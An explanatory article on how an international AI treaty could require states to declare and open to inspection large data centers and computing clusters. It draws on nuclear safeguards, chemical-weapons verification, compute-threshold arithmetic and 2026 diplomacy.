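# Data centers and computing clusters as declared facilities under an AI treaty

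## What a declared computing facility is and why a treaty might use it

A declared facility is a site that a state has reported under a treaty and opened to checks. The idea comes from arms control. Nuclear safeguards and the Chemical Weapons Convention both attach duties to particular plants, and inspectors visit to compare the state's report with what they find. A treaty on artificial intelligence could treat large data centers the same way. Governments would report them, the companies that run them would keep records, and inspectors would visit.

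No such treaty is in force, but researchers have written proposals. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit in California, is the most detailed and includes a complete example treaty with commentary. Understanding it and other proposals requires some vocabulary.

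### Chips, clusters and data centers

A data center is a building or campus that houses, powers and cools computers. One meant for AI has four main parts. The first is the AI chips, processors built mainly for training or running AI models, such as the GPUs of the American company NVIDIA or Google's TPUs. They are mounted in servers, often eight to a server, and the servers are mounted in racks. The second is the network of cables and switches that connects the chips. It matters nearly as much as the chips because each chip does a small share of a large job and has to swap intermediate results with the others many times a second. The third is the power supply, which includes a grid connection or an on-site plant, transformers, and usually batteries and generators for backup. The fourth is cooling, which is needed because nearly all the electricity the chips use becomes heat. NVIDIA rates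 its H100 chip at up to 700 watts, so 100,000 of them can draw 70 megawatts, not counting the network and the chillers.

A cluster is a set of chips networked so that they can work on one task. A data center may hold several clusters, each with a different customer, and a company can also link clusters in neighboring buildings into one. This complicates drafting a treaty, because satellites photograph buildings but models are trained on clusters. A rule about buildings could miss a large cluster that its owner has split between several small buildings. Applying the rule to clusters instead would require someone to go inside and trace the cabling.

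Training is the computation that sets or changes a model's parameters, the billions or trillions of numbers that determine how it behaves. Inference is running a trained model, for instance to answer a question. The same chips can do both, but a large training run keeps thousands of chips working together in sync for weeks or months, whereas inference consists of many small, mostly independent jobs. The two have become harder to distinguish because of reinforcement learning, a form of training in which a model makes many attempts at a task and the developer's software adjusts the parameters according to how well each attempt scored. Much of such a run is therefore inference. A treaty that forbids new models but permits the use of old ones depends on telling training and inference apart, and Scher and colleagues make this the first task of their monitoring system.

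### Counting computation

FLOP counts the total arithmetic operations performed, and FLOP/s is the number performed each second. The two are related as distance is to speed, and people often confuse them. A limit on a training run is expressed in FLOP, and a site's capacity in FLOP/s.

Since sites contain different chips, analysts measure their total computing capacity in H100-equivalents. One unit is the computing speed of one NVIDIA H100, about 989 trillion 16-bit operations a second, so a chip twice as fast counts as two. The unit is convenient but a little crude because it measures only speed. NVIDIA's H200 has the same rated speed as the H100, so it also counts as one, even though its extra memory makes it better at inference.

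Here is how the units fit together. Suppose a cluster has 10,000 H100s, and suppose they reach half their rated speed, because chips spend much of their time waiting for data:

10,000 × (989 × 10¹² FLOP/s) × 0.5 ≈ 4.9 × 10¹⁸ FLOP/s

A training run of 10²⁴ FLOP would then take about 200,000 seconds, or 56 hours. On 16 H100s at the same efficiency, it would take four years. Scher and colleagues estimate that training DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model released in January 2025, took around 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP. Using fewer chips doesn't change the total computation required, but it can delay the result until it is no longer worth having. Proposals to set duties by the size of a site all rely on this relationship between the number of chips and training time.

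### Five things a treaty could regulate

A treaty could attach its duties to at least five different objects:

- Chips: the parties would track each AI chip from the factory to its owner and restrict who may buy it, much as American export controls already do.
- Facilities: states would report computing sites above a certain size and let inspectors in.
- Training runs: developers would need permission for runs above some total of FLOP, or the treaty would forbid such runs outright.
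- Models: a finished model would have to pass tests before its developer could release it.
- Developers: the companies themselves would need licenses, submit to audits or report incidents, wherever their computers happen to stand.

A treaty can use several of these at once. The draft by Scher and colleagues limits training runs, sets up a system to track chips, and has separate prohibitions on research into better algorithms. Most of the checking of chip use happens at the facilities.

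That last role seems to be the main reason to include facilities in a treaty. Rules about models are the most direct, since models are what people worry about, but outsiders have a hard time checking them. The UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Verification of Frontier AI*, a brief by independent scientists who do not speak for the UN, lists many properties of advanced models that even their developers find difficult to verify, and rates current methods for reading a model's inner workings as inadequate for proving anything to another party. Rules about training runs are easier to express as a number, such as a FLOP total, but a foreign government cannot count the operations performed in a machine it cannot locate.

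### The case for facilities, and three objections

The sites that matter most are few, costly, fixed in place and visible. They are few because only a small number of companies can train the most advanced models. Scher and colleagues put the price of 16 H100 chips at about $500,000 in 2025, or some $31,000 each, so the chips alone for a site with 100,000 of them would cost about $3 billion. An owner cannot easily move a site away from its substation and cooling plant when inspectors announce a visit. A large site is visible because it takes a long time to build, in the open, and then draws power and gives off heat for as long as it operates.

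This argument is strong because the properties occur together. A state that wanted to cheat in a way that mattered would need a lot of computation soon. That requires many closely connected chips, which in turn need a large electricity supply and cooling plant. Making the project harder to detect would therefore also slow it down.

The UN Scientific Advisory Board argues along similar lines for checking computing power in general. Its brief describes computing power as necessary, detectable, excludable (others can withhold it), quantifiable and concentrated. The Board also says that training requirements have doubled roughly every six months for a decade. Of the five properties, detectability and quantifiability support declaring facilities in particular. Excludability is more an argument for controlling chips, and so is the Board's best-known example of concentration, that one company, TSMC,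 makes about 90% of the most advanced AI chips. Smugglers can carry chips across borders, so a register of sites and a register of chips would each cover gaps in the other.

Critics have three main objections. First, a site's size and power draw are weak evidence of how it is used. The Board concedes that even tamper-detecting power meters and bandwidth monitors cannot show what the chips are computing. Second, developers can spread work over many sites, including rented capacity in countries outside the treaty. Third, small sites are hard to find because 16 H100s fit in two ordinary servers.

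Small sites become a bigger problem over time as algorithms improve. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that developers keep getting more capability from the same amount of training computation. A site too small to worry about in one year may therefore be large enough to be a concern a few years later.

Experts disagree about how far inspection and new equipment could answer the objection about use. Harack, Trager and colleagues (2025), in *Verification for International AI Governance*, conclude that states could verify rules on data-center AI within a few years if they made a serious effort. In one of their schemes, the parties would install special-purpose verification hardware in data centers and build a jointly verified data center that can check secret material without exposing it. For verification built into the chips themselves, the UN Scientific Advisory Board reports expert estimates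 ranging from two years and tens of millions of dollars to completely impossible. Given that range, it would be unwise to design a treaty that works only if the hardware is developed. Declarations and visits need no new chips, which is a good reason to begin with them.

### Where diplomacy stands in December 2026

Governments now talk about AI a great deal, but almost none of the talk concerns computing sites. At the UN General Assembly's debate in September 2026, 128 delegations raised AI, compared with five in 2022, according to Xinhua's *UN General Assembly concludes general debate* (2026).

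The closest thing the United States has to a domestic AI safety agreement is the voluntary White House accord of September 29, 2026. President Trump and technology executives signed it after a meeting attended by senior figures from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and NVIDIA. According to The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026), the companies promised to work with independent auditors on whether their systems behave as designed, and to try to keep those systems from hacking into others. These commitments apply to developers, while Trump's support for data centers at the event was for building more of them quickly.

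The United States and China agreed in late September to hold talks on the risks and benefits of AI, with the next round due by November, and to set up a line for alerting each other to serious incidents. The American name for the talks is the "Super Intelligence Dialogue", but only because the Trump administration uses "super intelligence" to mean AI in general. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, pointed out that nobody had made clear which incidents would count. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said on November 10 that he also expected the two sides to compare methods for testing advanced models before release. ChinaTechNews.com's *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) describes this plan.

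Trump and Xi Jinping then met in Shenzhen on November 19. Bessent said they agreed that no major military operation should start without a human being involved (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). Neither government has explained how this would work in practice (Udinmwen, *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, 2026). A rule about military operations is also a strange place to start if the aim is an agreement that each side can check. Harack and colleagues expect severe political obstacles to detailed rules for AI in mobile devices such as weapons, and are much more hopeful about data centers.

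At the same summit, Trump opposed global rules that could constrain AI, while Xi urged the two countries to coordinate on safety, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026). Three days earlier, the US Commerce Department had further restricted China's access to advanced chips, including chips in overseas data centers where Chinese customers rent computing time. That measure comes closer to regulating facilities than anything in the dialogue, but the US imposed it unilaterally. Trump and Xi are due to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami.

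The UN process is broader and slower. A scientific panel of 40 experts began a three-year term in February 2026 (Mills 2026, *UN Pushes AI Governance as China Courts Developing Nations*). In September, Singapore proposed a UN framework convention on AI safety. Its foreign minister, Vivian Balakrishnan, thinks it is too late to ask for a pause and wants institutions that can set safeguards and standards (Garekar 2026, *Singapore proposes a UN framework convention on AI safety*). A month later, at a leaders' meeting hosted by Norway and Finland, Singapore's prime minister proposed an international pilot for reporting AI incidents (AsiaOne 2026, *PM Wong proposes international AI incident-reporting pilot to strengthen frontier AI safety*).

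Even modest texts on AI divide UN members. In late November a General Assembly committee approved a Russian draft resolution on AI governance by 79 votes to 57, with more than 40 abstentions. According to EconoTimes' *UN committee approves AI governance draft after divided vote* (2026), the draft affirms the UN's role in bringing countries together on non-military AI. The United States, the United Kingdom and the European Union objected. The full Assembly will consider the draft in December, according to Kommersant's *Зампостпреда при ООН* (2026).

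### What the proposals are for

The proposals share a good deal of machinery but have quite different purposes, and the purpose decides how demanding the machinery must be.

The lightest version is a transparency or warning agreement, in which each party learns roughly how much computing power the others have and hears in advance about unusually large projects. The UN Scientific Advisory Board describes a similar system, in which a developer would notify its government or an international body before training a highly capable model, and the company supplying the computing power would confirm the notice before granting access. The rule would at first cover only large training runs. The same system could later support licenses for developers.

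Scher and colleagues want to halt progress toward superintelligence, which they define as AI substantially smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks, until developers can proceed safely, which could take decades. They believe that superintelligence built with present methods would probably escape human control, and that even a 10% chance of extinction would justify a halt. A council led by the United States and China would govern their proposed agreement. The agreement would forbid training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP, require approval for those above 10²², and prohibit anyone from keeping more than 16 H100-equivalents together outside a monitored facility. Inspectors would at first have continuous physical access to the chips.

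They acknowledge that the halt would forgo useful AI, give up the American lead, put some secrets at risk during inspections and impose costs on industry and financial markets. They also say that the political will for it does not exist, and nothing in the past year's diplomacy suggests otherwise. In November 2025 they thought their limits would be technically sufficient if states adopted them at once, but warned that better algorithms could weaken them, and AI has advanced a great deal since then.

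A reader who rejects the draft's aim can still use much of it, but should be careful about borrowing its numerical limits. They are low because a single successful secret project would defeat a halt. Scher and colleagues estimate that an American pause without China might gain about six months, and a pause by both countries without global enforcement perhaps a couple of years. An agreement meant to give warning can tolerate far more undeclared chips. If its parties overlook a few hundred in a warehouse, they still know about the sites of the largest training runs, which are the ones they wanted warning of.

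## How nuclear and chemical treaties attach duties to sites

Two inspection systems have run long enough to be worth copying. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), in Vienna, follows civilian nuclear material from site to site to check that states do not divert it to weapons. The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), in The Hague, inspects chemical plants, which the Chemical Weapons Convention sorts by what they make and how much of it. Data centers have something in common with what each system inspects.

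### Nuclear safeguards

States that join the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty without nuclear weapons accept safeguards based on the IAEA's *The Structure and Content of Agreements Between the Agency and States* (1972). The safeguards cover all nuclear material in a state's peaceful activities and are meant to detect quickly any diversion of a "significant quantity". Bunn's *International Safeguards* gives this quantity as 8 kilograms of plutonium, or 25 kilograms of uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium. For highly enriched uranium, the IAEA (2025) aims to detect such a diversion within a month.

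Within 30 days of the end of the month in which the agreement takes effect, the state must submit an initial inventory of all the nuclear material the agreement covers. It must also supply design information describing each facility's purpose, capacity, location and layout, and the route that nuclear material takes through it. For a new plant, the state must supply this information before any nuclear material arrives.

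Reactors, enrichment plants and a few other types of plant count as facilities at any size. So does any other place that customarily uses more than one "effective kilogram" of nuclear material, a unit that gives more weight to material closer to weapons use. A kilogram of plutonium counts as one. For uranium enriched to 1% or more, the formula is the weight in kilograms times the square of the enrichment, so these two stocks are equal:

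400 kg at 5% enrichment: 400 × 0.05² = 1

1.23 kg at 90% enrichment: 1.23 × 0.9² ≈ 1

The H100-equivalent does a similar job for chips, though it weights them only by speed.

The accounts then have to keep up with the material. Each facility has one or more "material balance areas", zones where the operator can measure everything that goes in or out. The state reports the changes in each area within 30 days of the end of the month, and from time to time the operator takes stock. Two sums follow:

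book inventory = last physical count + material in − material out

material unaccounted for = book inventory − new physical count

Suppose a fuel plant had 1,000 kilograms of nuclear material at its last count, then received 300 and shipped 280. Its books should show 1,020. If the new count comes to 1,018, 2 kilograms are unaccounted for. The gap may be measurement error, because powders and liquids are hard to measure exactly, so the IAEA states the figure with its limits of accuracy. A gap of this size would be of little concern for ordinary reactor fuel, but for plutonium it is a quarter of a significant quantity.

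On routine visits, inspectors compare the reports with the plant's records and take their own measurements. They usually give a week's notice, or 24 hours for stores and processing plants that hold plutonium or uranium enriched above 5%, and they may make some visits unannounced. The agreement confines routine visits to "strategic points" that the state and the agency have agreed in advance. It also limits the amount of inspection, which for reactors works out at a maximum of 50 inspector-days each per year.

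Between visits, the IAEA relies largely on seals and cameras, and also uses radiation and power monitors. An intact seal on a container means that nobody has opened it since the last inspection, so inspectors need not measure the contents again. In 2025 the agency verified more than 24,000 seals, maintained nearly 1,400 cameras and carried out nearly 3,000 field verifications, according to Xinhua's *IAEA safeguards symposium opens with focus on innovation, resilience, shared responsibility* (2026). The IAEA says it does this with a core of about 275 regular field inspectors.

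Iran has shown how quickly such knowledge becomes outdated. After the American and Israeli attacks of June 2025, Iran kept inspectors away from the damaged sites. The IAEA (2026) told its governing board in March that it had not had access to Iran's declared enriched uranium for more than eight months and could give no assurance that Iran had not diverted it. An interim accord between the United States and Iran promised new access in June. *Iran deal grants access to nuclear inspectors, IAEA chief says* (Kelly, 2026) reported that inspectors would first check whether the old seals were intact and whether any material was missing. The IAEA estimated that Iran had held 440.9 kilograms of uranium enriched to up to 60%, roughly ten significant quantities. Inspectors could compare what they found with that last known figure, but the accounts contained no information about the months in between.

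### What Iraq changed

Safeguards of this kind check what a state has declared. After the 1991 Gulf War, inspectors uncovered an extensive secret weapons program in Iraq that annual inspections of declared facilities had almost entirely missed, as Kerr and Nikitin (2017) recount in a paper for the US Congress. Some of the work took place in buildings next to ones the IAEA was inspecting, according to *Review of the Negotiation of the Model Protocol Additional to the Agreement(s)*. Inspectors could normally visit only the agreed strategic points. They could request a special inspection elsewhere, but the 1972 text required them to consult the state first and get its agreement to any extra access, with disputes going to the IAEA's board.

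The IAEA's members responded in 1997 with a model Additional Protocol. States that accept it report more, including their trade in certain nuclear-related items, and admit inspectors at short notice to sites they may never have declared. Inspectors can also take environmental samples at those sites to look for particles of nuclear material. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation also lists multiple-entry visas valid for at least a year among the protocol's measures, since waiting for a visa would undermine short-notice access.

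The Additional Protocol is voluntary. By the end of June 2025, the IAEA had safeguards agreements in force with 191 states and Additional Protocols in force with 144. Nuclear-weapon states choose which of the Protocol's measures to accept, according to the IAEA's foreword to the model text.

Under a computing treaty, inspectors could visit every declared data center on schedule, find every chip in its place, and learn nothing about an undeclared one across the road. It took a war to expose Iraq's nuclear program, and rules on access to undeclared sites came six years later. A treaty on data centers would do better to include such rules from the start.

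### Chemical plants by risk and tonnage

The Chemical Weapons Convention sorts chemicals into three lists, or schedules, with stricter rules for the more dangerous ones. The OPCW's *Controlled Chemicals* describes Schedule 1 as chemicals that have served as weapons, or easily could, and that have few if any peaceful uses. A state may produce no more than one tonne of them a year. Under *15 C.F.R. Part 716*, from the US Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), a Schedule 1 facility is subject to inspection once it has produced more than 100 grams in total. Schedule 3 covers old weapons and precursors that industry makes in large commercial quantities, and Schedule 2 falls between the two.

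A fourth category covers plants that make none of these but produce large amounts of other organic chemicals. The threshold is lower for compounds containing phosphorus, sulfur or fluorine, elements found in many chemical weapons. Plants that make only hydrocarbons or explosives are exempt. The Chemical Weapons Convention's *Annex on Implementation and Verification* sets the thresholds, which apply to a year's activity.

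| Category | Declare above | Inspect above | Minimum notice | Longest visit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Schedule 2 | 1 kg, 100 kg or 1 tonne, depending on the chemical | 10 kg, 1 tonne or 10 tonnes | 48 hours | 96 hours |
| Schedule 3 | 30 tonnes | 200 tonnes | 120 hours | 24 hours |
| Other organic chemicals | 200 tonnes | 200 tonnes | 120 hours | 24 hours |
| Other organic chemicals with phosphorus, sulfur or fluorine | 30 tonnes | 200 tonnes | 120 hours | 24 hours |

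In most rows the inspection threshold is seven to ten times the declaration threshold. The OPCW therefore receives declarations from many more plants than it can inspect, and it can see when a plant is approaching the inspection threshold. Under Schedule 2, a site must declare if it crossed the declaration threshold in any of the past three years or expects to in the next one, so an owner cannot avoid declaring by having one year of low activity.

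Inspectors look mainly for chemicals that should not be there. At a Schedule 2 plant, they check production against the declaration and take samples to confirm that nobody is making undeclared scheduled chemicals, above all those in Schedule 1. At Schedule 3 and other plants, the visit is meant particularly to confirm this. The host can protect commercial secrets through managed access, and a state that suspects cheating can demand a separate challenge inspection.

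The Chemical Weapons Convention also limits how often a state can be inspected. Schedule 3 and other plants share a yearly cap of three inspections plus 5% of the number of such sites the state has declared, up to a maximum of 20. A country with 100 sites could get eight inspections a year, while one with 1,000 could get 20, or one for every 50 sites. This spreads the burden fairly across a large industry with plants in many countries. The rule would work poorly for AI because the few countries with the most computing would get the fewest inspections relative to what they own.

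### Which is closer to a data center

The closest parallel to data centers is probably the fourth chemical category. BIS explains that inspectors visit these plants because they are capable of producing toxic chemicals, and the UK government (2016) similarly points to their "versatile production capabilities". Nearly all of these plants, like nearly all data centers, do ordinary commercial work. The concern in both cases is what else their owners could use the same equipment to do.

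The chemical rules mostly set thresholds by the tonnes made or used in a year. The equivalent for a data center would be the total FLOP performed. Outsiders cannot see that total, so proposals such as the one by Scher and colleagues set their threshold by installed chips. This is much easier to check, but it is stricter on owners because a site full of idle machines must still report.

Chips themselves could be recorded in accounts like those for nuclear material, and in one respect they suit that method better than uranium does. The IAEA's rules distinguish bulk material from separate items, and chips are separate items, so inspectors can count them with no margin of error. If the records list 10,000 chips and an inspector finds 9,990, the inspector knows that exactly ten are missing. The accounts could also record transfers of chips between sites.

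But accounting for every chip proves less than accounting for all the uranium. A state has to remove enriched uranium from storage to make a bomb, whereas a company can divert declared chips to a forbidden training run without moving them. A treaty could sensibly borrow nuclear accounting to track chips and the chemical categories to decide which sites to visit, but it would still need a way to find out what the chips were being used for.

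### Who does the inspecting

Uppsala University's Alva Myrdal Centre, in Sweden, keeps a database of arms control agreements, and in April 2026 about 60 people spent two days searching it for lessons about AI. *How Should We “Inspect” Artificial Intelligence?*, a study by Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari that came out of the event, covers 99 mechanisms for verifying compliance in 33 treaties from 1959 to 2015.

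They found that the number of parties goes a long way toward predicting who inspects. In bilateral treaties, the two sides inspect each other in 95% of cases. Under the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles, for example, thirty American inspectors lived beside a Soviet missile factory at Votkinsk and watched every truck that left, while Soviet inspectors did the same at a plant in Utah. In multilateral treaties, an institution does the inspecting in 47.4% of cases. Chennery, Rakhmatulla and colleagues, in *Who Watches?*, break this down further: 26% of multilateral mechanisms use a body that the treaty set up and 21% use an outside one. (They count 31 agreements rather than 33, but the same 99 mechanisms.)

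Institutions also use remote monitoring, such as cameras and sensors that transmit data, at eight to nine times the rate of states that inspect each other. Andersson Sundén and colleagues conclude that an AI treaty should rely first on continuous monitoring of computing and keep site visits as a backstop. They don't report the counts behind the ratio, however, and their percentages imply only about 21 institutional mechanisms in the whole dataset. The cause of the difference is also unclear. Institutions may favor cameras because they often watch plants that run for decades, whereas many bilateral treaties count missiles. If so, the finding still supports monitoring data centers, which run all the time, but it would apply equally to a bilateral treaty.

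One proposal would create a new organization modeled on two existing ones. It would work with industry as the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons does. Its technical model would be the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty Organization, whose network of 337 facilities monitors the world for nuclear explosions. The new organization's equivalent, a Global AI Monitoring Network, would collect data on power grids, chip exports and cloud use, plus any measurements companies volunteered. Inspectors would visit the largest sites routinely, and others after an anomaly or at a state's request. Some anomalies would trigger a challenge inspection automatically, because states are reluctant to accuse a country that has a powerful ally.

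The automatic trigger is the most original part, and it addresses a real weakness. The comparison with nuclear test monitoring is less convincing. A seismic station can detect an explosion in another country without that country's cooperation, but data on electricity and cloud use come largely from the companies and governments under inspection. A jump in either kind of use can also have many innocent causes, and an automatic trigger that often raised false alarms would soon lose support.

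The two Uppsala teams also disagree about where to begin. Andersson Sundén and colleagues think bilateral arrangements will not be enough for AI. Chennery and colleagues would start with governments overseeing AI labs bilaterally and build an international inspectorate over the longer term. If the first serious agreement is between the United States and China, the historical pattern supports starting bilaterally, with American and Chinese inspectors in each other's data centers.

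The dataset is limited to treaties whose parties agreed to some form of checking, which the parties to many other treaties never did. In a separate analysis of 128 agreements from 1817 to 2021, the Alva Myrdal Centre (2026) found that 40% of regulated weapons have no oversight.

### Where the comparison breaks down

Andersson Sundén and colleagues name three weaknesses in their own analogy, beginning with dual use. Sarin, a nerve agent, has no civilian use, while a GPU cluster can train both medical models and cyberweapons. The contrast is slightly unfair to the older treaties, because uranium also has civilian uses and most plants covered by the chemical rules make harmless products. But inspectors under those treaties can look for something specific, such as a banned molecule in a pipe, and nobody has a comparable test for a dangerous model. A treaty could reduce this problem by limiting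 chips or FLOP instead of asking inspectors to judge danger, although such a limit is only a rough proxy for what people fear.

Pay is the second weakness. IAEA and OPCW inspectors earn $80,000 to $130,000 a year, while senior engineers at the leading AI companies may earn $500,000 to $3 million. The OPCW also limits its staff to seven years, so it already loses experienced people. Pay looks more manageable than the other weaknesses because technicians and network engineers can count chips, check seals and trace cables, and only some of the team would need to understand frontier training. Even 275 inspectors at $500,000 each would cost about $140 million a year, less than 5% of the price of the chips in one site with 100,000 H100s. Persuading governments to pay inspectors more than ministers may be harder than finding the money.

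The third is speed. The chemical inspection rules of 1997 still largely work because chemical weapons have changed little, whereas AI capabilities change within 6 to 24 months. A treaty that fixed its numbers in the main text would soon be out of date. Nuclear safeguards offer a partial remedy by putting the working details in "Subsidiary Arrangements", which the IAEA and the state can change without amending the agreement. But both must consent, and a state about to cross a threshold has a reason to refuse.

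Nuclear safeguards on a batch of material end once it has been consumed or diluted beyond use, but computing does not consume a chip, which can start another job as soon as the last one ends. The cluster in the earlier example, with 10,000 H100s running at half their rated speed, could in 56 hours reach the ceiling of 10²⁴ FLOP that Scher and colleagues propose. In a year, it could complete a training run more than 150 times as large. Inspectors who counted the chips on January 1 and December 31 would not detect that run, because they would find the same 10,000 chips both times.

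A finished computation also leaves almost nothing behind in the hardware. Chemical and nuclear inspectors can take samples, and residue may survive an owner's efforts to clean up. A chip used to train a forbidden model is physically much the same as one used all year to answer customers' questions. New data overwrite the old in its memory, and the owner can send the finished model abroad as a file and delete the original. Logs may record what happened, but the operator keeps them. Schwab, in *Arms Control Trigger Mechanisms*, also from the Uppsala event, likewise says that AI cannot be adequately inspected by physical means. Power use and network traffic give some information about a job, but only if someone records them while it runs. The meters would therefore have to be in place before the violation, whereas a nuclear inspector can sometimes find particles on a wall years later.

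## How large a cluster must be before it is declared

Meters record activity only at the sites where they are installed, so a treaty has to settle in advance which sites it covers. Usually it sets a size above which a state must declare a cluster. If this threshold is too high, developers can do the training that worries the parties at sites that no one has to declare, and if it is too low, inspectors spend their time on university labs. The unit matters almost as much as the number, because chips get faster every year and the same power or floor area can then support more computing.

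### What to count

Counting chips is the simplest rule, but chips differ in how much computing they can do. A limit of 1,000 chips would count old and new chips equally, giving owners a reason to buy fewer, faster ones. It would also require a definition of an AI chip. Because no clear line separates AI chips from other advanced chips, Scher and colleagues use a cluster's total computing capacity instead.

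Capacity is usually measured in FLOP/s, which depends on the precision, or length in bits, of the numbers a chip calculates with. Chips can use 16, 8 or sometimes 4 bits, and shorter numbers are quicker to process. An H100 runs twice as fast at 8 bits as at 16. The physicist Anthony Aguirre, in Keep the Future Human's *How to not build AGI*, equates 10¹⁸ FLOP/s with about 1,000 H100s, or with about 100 of NVIDIA's newer B200 chips. At 16 bits, a B200 is a little more than twice as fast as an H100, so he seems to be using a lower precision for the B200. A FLOP/s threshold that doesn't specify the precision can therefore be several times too high or too low.

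Scher and colleagues deal with this by also defining the H100-equivalent through "total processing performance", which multiplies speed by the length of the numbers. For the H100, in trillions of operations a second:

16-bit: 989 × 16 ≈ 15,800

8-bit: 1,979 × 8 ≈ 15,800

The score comes out the same either way, so an owner gains nothing by choosing a convenient format.

A threshold based on computing speed does not account for memory, which limits how large a model a cluster can hold. Memory would make a poor threshold by itself, since slow, old chips can have plenty of it, but it is useful as a second test. Network speed is also better as a second test. Chips need fast links to train a large model together in the usual way, but an owner can upgrade cables and switches after an inspection, and chips on slow links can still do a lot of inference.

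Floor area is probably the weakest measure. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) estimates that 10,000 H100-equivalents need roughly 2,000 square meters, less than a third of a soccer field. A building of that size could equally be used for disk storage.

### Why megawatts drift

Electrical power looks more promising because utilities already meter it and outsiders can estimate it, but each generation of chips does more computing with the same electricity. Google's data center in Omaha, Nebraska, is a good example because its buildings all have about the same power supply. Epoch AI's *Google Omaha*, an entry in the research group's directory of large AI sites, estimates that the site had 199,000 H100-equivalents on 237 megawatts in September 2026 and projects 904,000 on 395 megawatts in the third quarter of 2028. The power figures cover computing equipment but not cooling.

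2026: 237,000,000 watts ÷ 199,000 ≈ 1,190 watts per H100-equivalent

2028: 395,000,000 watts ÷ 904,000 ≈ 440 watts per H100-equivalent

The averages hide how fast the change is, because the older buildings keep their older chips. Crediting each increase in capacity to the building that opened at the time gives this:

| Building | Opening | Power | H100-equivalents added | Watts per H100-equivalent |
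|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | April 2024 | 79 MW | 40,000 | 1,975 |
| 2 | November 2024 | 79 MW | 48,000 | 1,650 |
| 3 | June 2026 | 79 MW | 111,000 | 710 |
| 4 | January 2028 (projected) | 79 MW | 304,000 | 260 |
| 5 | July 2028 (projected) | 79 MW | 401,000 | 200 |

The last two rows are uncertain. Google had not started construction on either building by May 2026, and Epoch AI expects them mainly because there is enough cleared land. But the first three buildings alone show a fall of almost two-thirds in 26 months.

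A treaty that required declaration above 10 megawatts would allow more undeclared computing as efficiency improved, even if the parties never decided to relax the rule. At Omaha's present average efficiency, it would allow about 8,400 undeclared H100-equivalents. That would rise to about 23,000 at the 2028 average and about 50,000 at the efficiency projected for the fifth building.

A threshold in FLOP/s, by contrast, becomes stricter over time because the machines it covers get cheaper. Aguirre cites a finding that the same computing performance has cost about 30% less each year. If that continues, the 16 H100-equivalents that cost $500,000 in 2025 will cost about $84,000 in 2030, and many more small firms and university departments will have them. This seems preferable to a megawatt rule that becomes too lax without anyone complaining, because the parties would hear complaints from owners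 and could raise the threshold.

### The covered chip cluster

Scher and colleagues combine speed, memory, location and network links in one definition. A "covered chip cluster" is any set of AI chips with more than 16 H100-equivalents of speed, or with more memory than 16 H100s have, which is 1,280 gigabytes. States must keep every such cluster in a declared facility. Chips count together if they meet any one of three conditions:

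- They are physically in the same place.
- The links between their servers add up to more than 25 gigabits a second.
- Their owner has networked them to perform workloads together.

Two servers with eight H100s each have exactly 16 chips, so they are not covered. A third server in the same building brings the total to 24 and makes all three a covered cluster, even if no cable joins them. This is sensible because an owner could otherwise avoid declaring the cluster by unplugging a cable before inspectors arrived. But the definition doesn't specify a distance for "the same place", and owners of neighboring buildings would argue about whether their chips count together. A single GB200 NVL72, an NVIDIA system with 72 chips in one rack, is well over the threshold.

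The figure of 25 gigabits a second is meant to exempt ordinary people, because internet connections outside data centers are slower than that. The condition about shared workloads also covers chips on different continents joined by a slow link, as long as they work on one job. An inspector can check a location or a cable by looking, but applying this condition requires finding out what the chips are doing, at sites that nobody has declared. It therefore does little to help the parties discover a violation, though it gives them grounds to punish one they know about.

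The memory test lowers the number of chips needed to cross the line for some models. Ten NVIDIA H200s, with 141 gigabytes of memory each, cross it even though their combined speed is well below the speed threshold. Scher and colleagues included the test to make it harder to spread a forbidden training run over many small sites. The website of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a 2025 book on the dangers of superintelligence, has another version of the treaty. Its *Article II* counts only speed, and a note there says that 16 is twice the number the book describes as clearly safe.

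The draft also forbids owners to break up a covered cluster, or to rotate chips among sites, in order to stay below the threshold.

### Where the number 16 comes from

Scher and colleagues chose 16 to fit their limits on training. They assume that the chips work at 8-bit precision and reach half their rated speed:

16 × (1,979 × 10¹² FLOP/s) × 0.5 ≈ 1.6 × 10¹⁶ FLOP/s

10²² FLOP ÷ (1.6 × 10¹⁶ FLOP/s) ≈ 630,000 seconds, or 7.3 days

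10²⁴ FLOP ÷ (1.6 × 10¹⁶ FLOP/s) ≈ 63 million seconds, or two years

The owner of an undeclared cluster could thus take about a week to reach the level at which training needs approval, and two years to reach the level at which the draft forbids it. These times depend on the number format, which developers are free to change. With 16-bit numbers, both times double. By the same reasoning, chips that can train with 4-bit numbers would reach the forbidden level in only one year, because the draft counts every operation the same, however short the numbers are.

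Scher and colleagues also chose 16 H100s because very few individuals own that many, so hobbyists would not break the rule by accident, and because a lower number would be even harder to enforce. Their employer, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), concedes in a separate explanation of the limits that even clusters of 16 probably cannot be monitored reliably. The threshold mostly makes cheating slow. MIRI notes that a two-year training run would be unprecedentedly long, and that someone might detect it in that time.

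Judged against the largest models, 16 looks far too low. The biggest training runs of 2025 took about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP. At 16-bit precision and half the rated speed, 16 H100s would need

5 × 10²⁶ ÷ (16 × 10¹⁵ × 0.5) ≈ 6.3 × 10¹⁰ seconds, or about 2,000 years.

Training runs of that size have not caused a catastrophe, and a cluster of 64 H100s would take about 50 years to match one, even with algorithms ten times as efficient. There is therefore little reason to stop anyone from owning a cluster that small.

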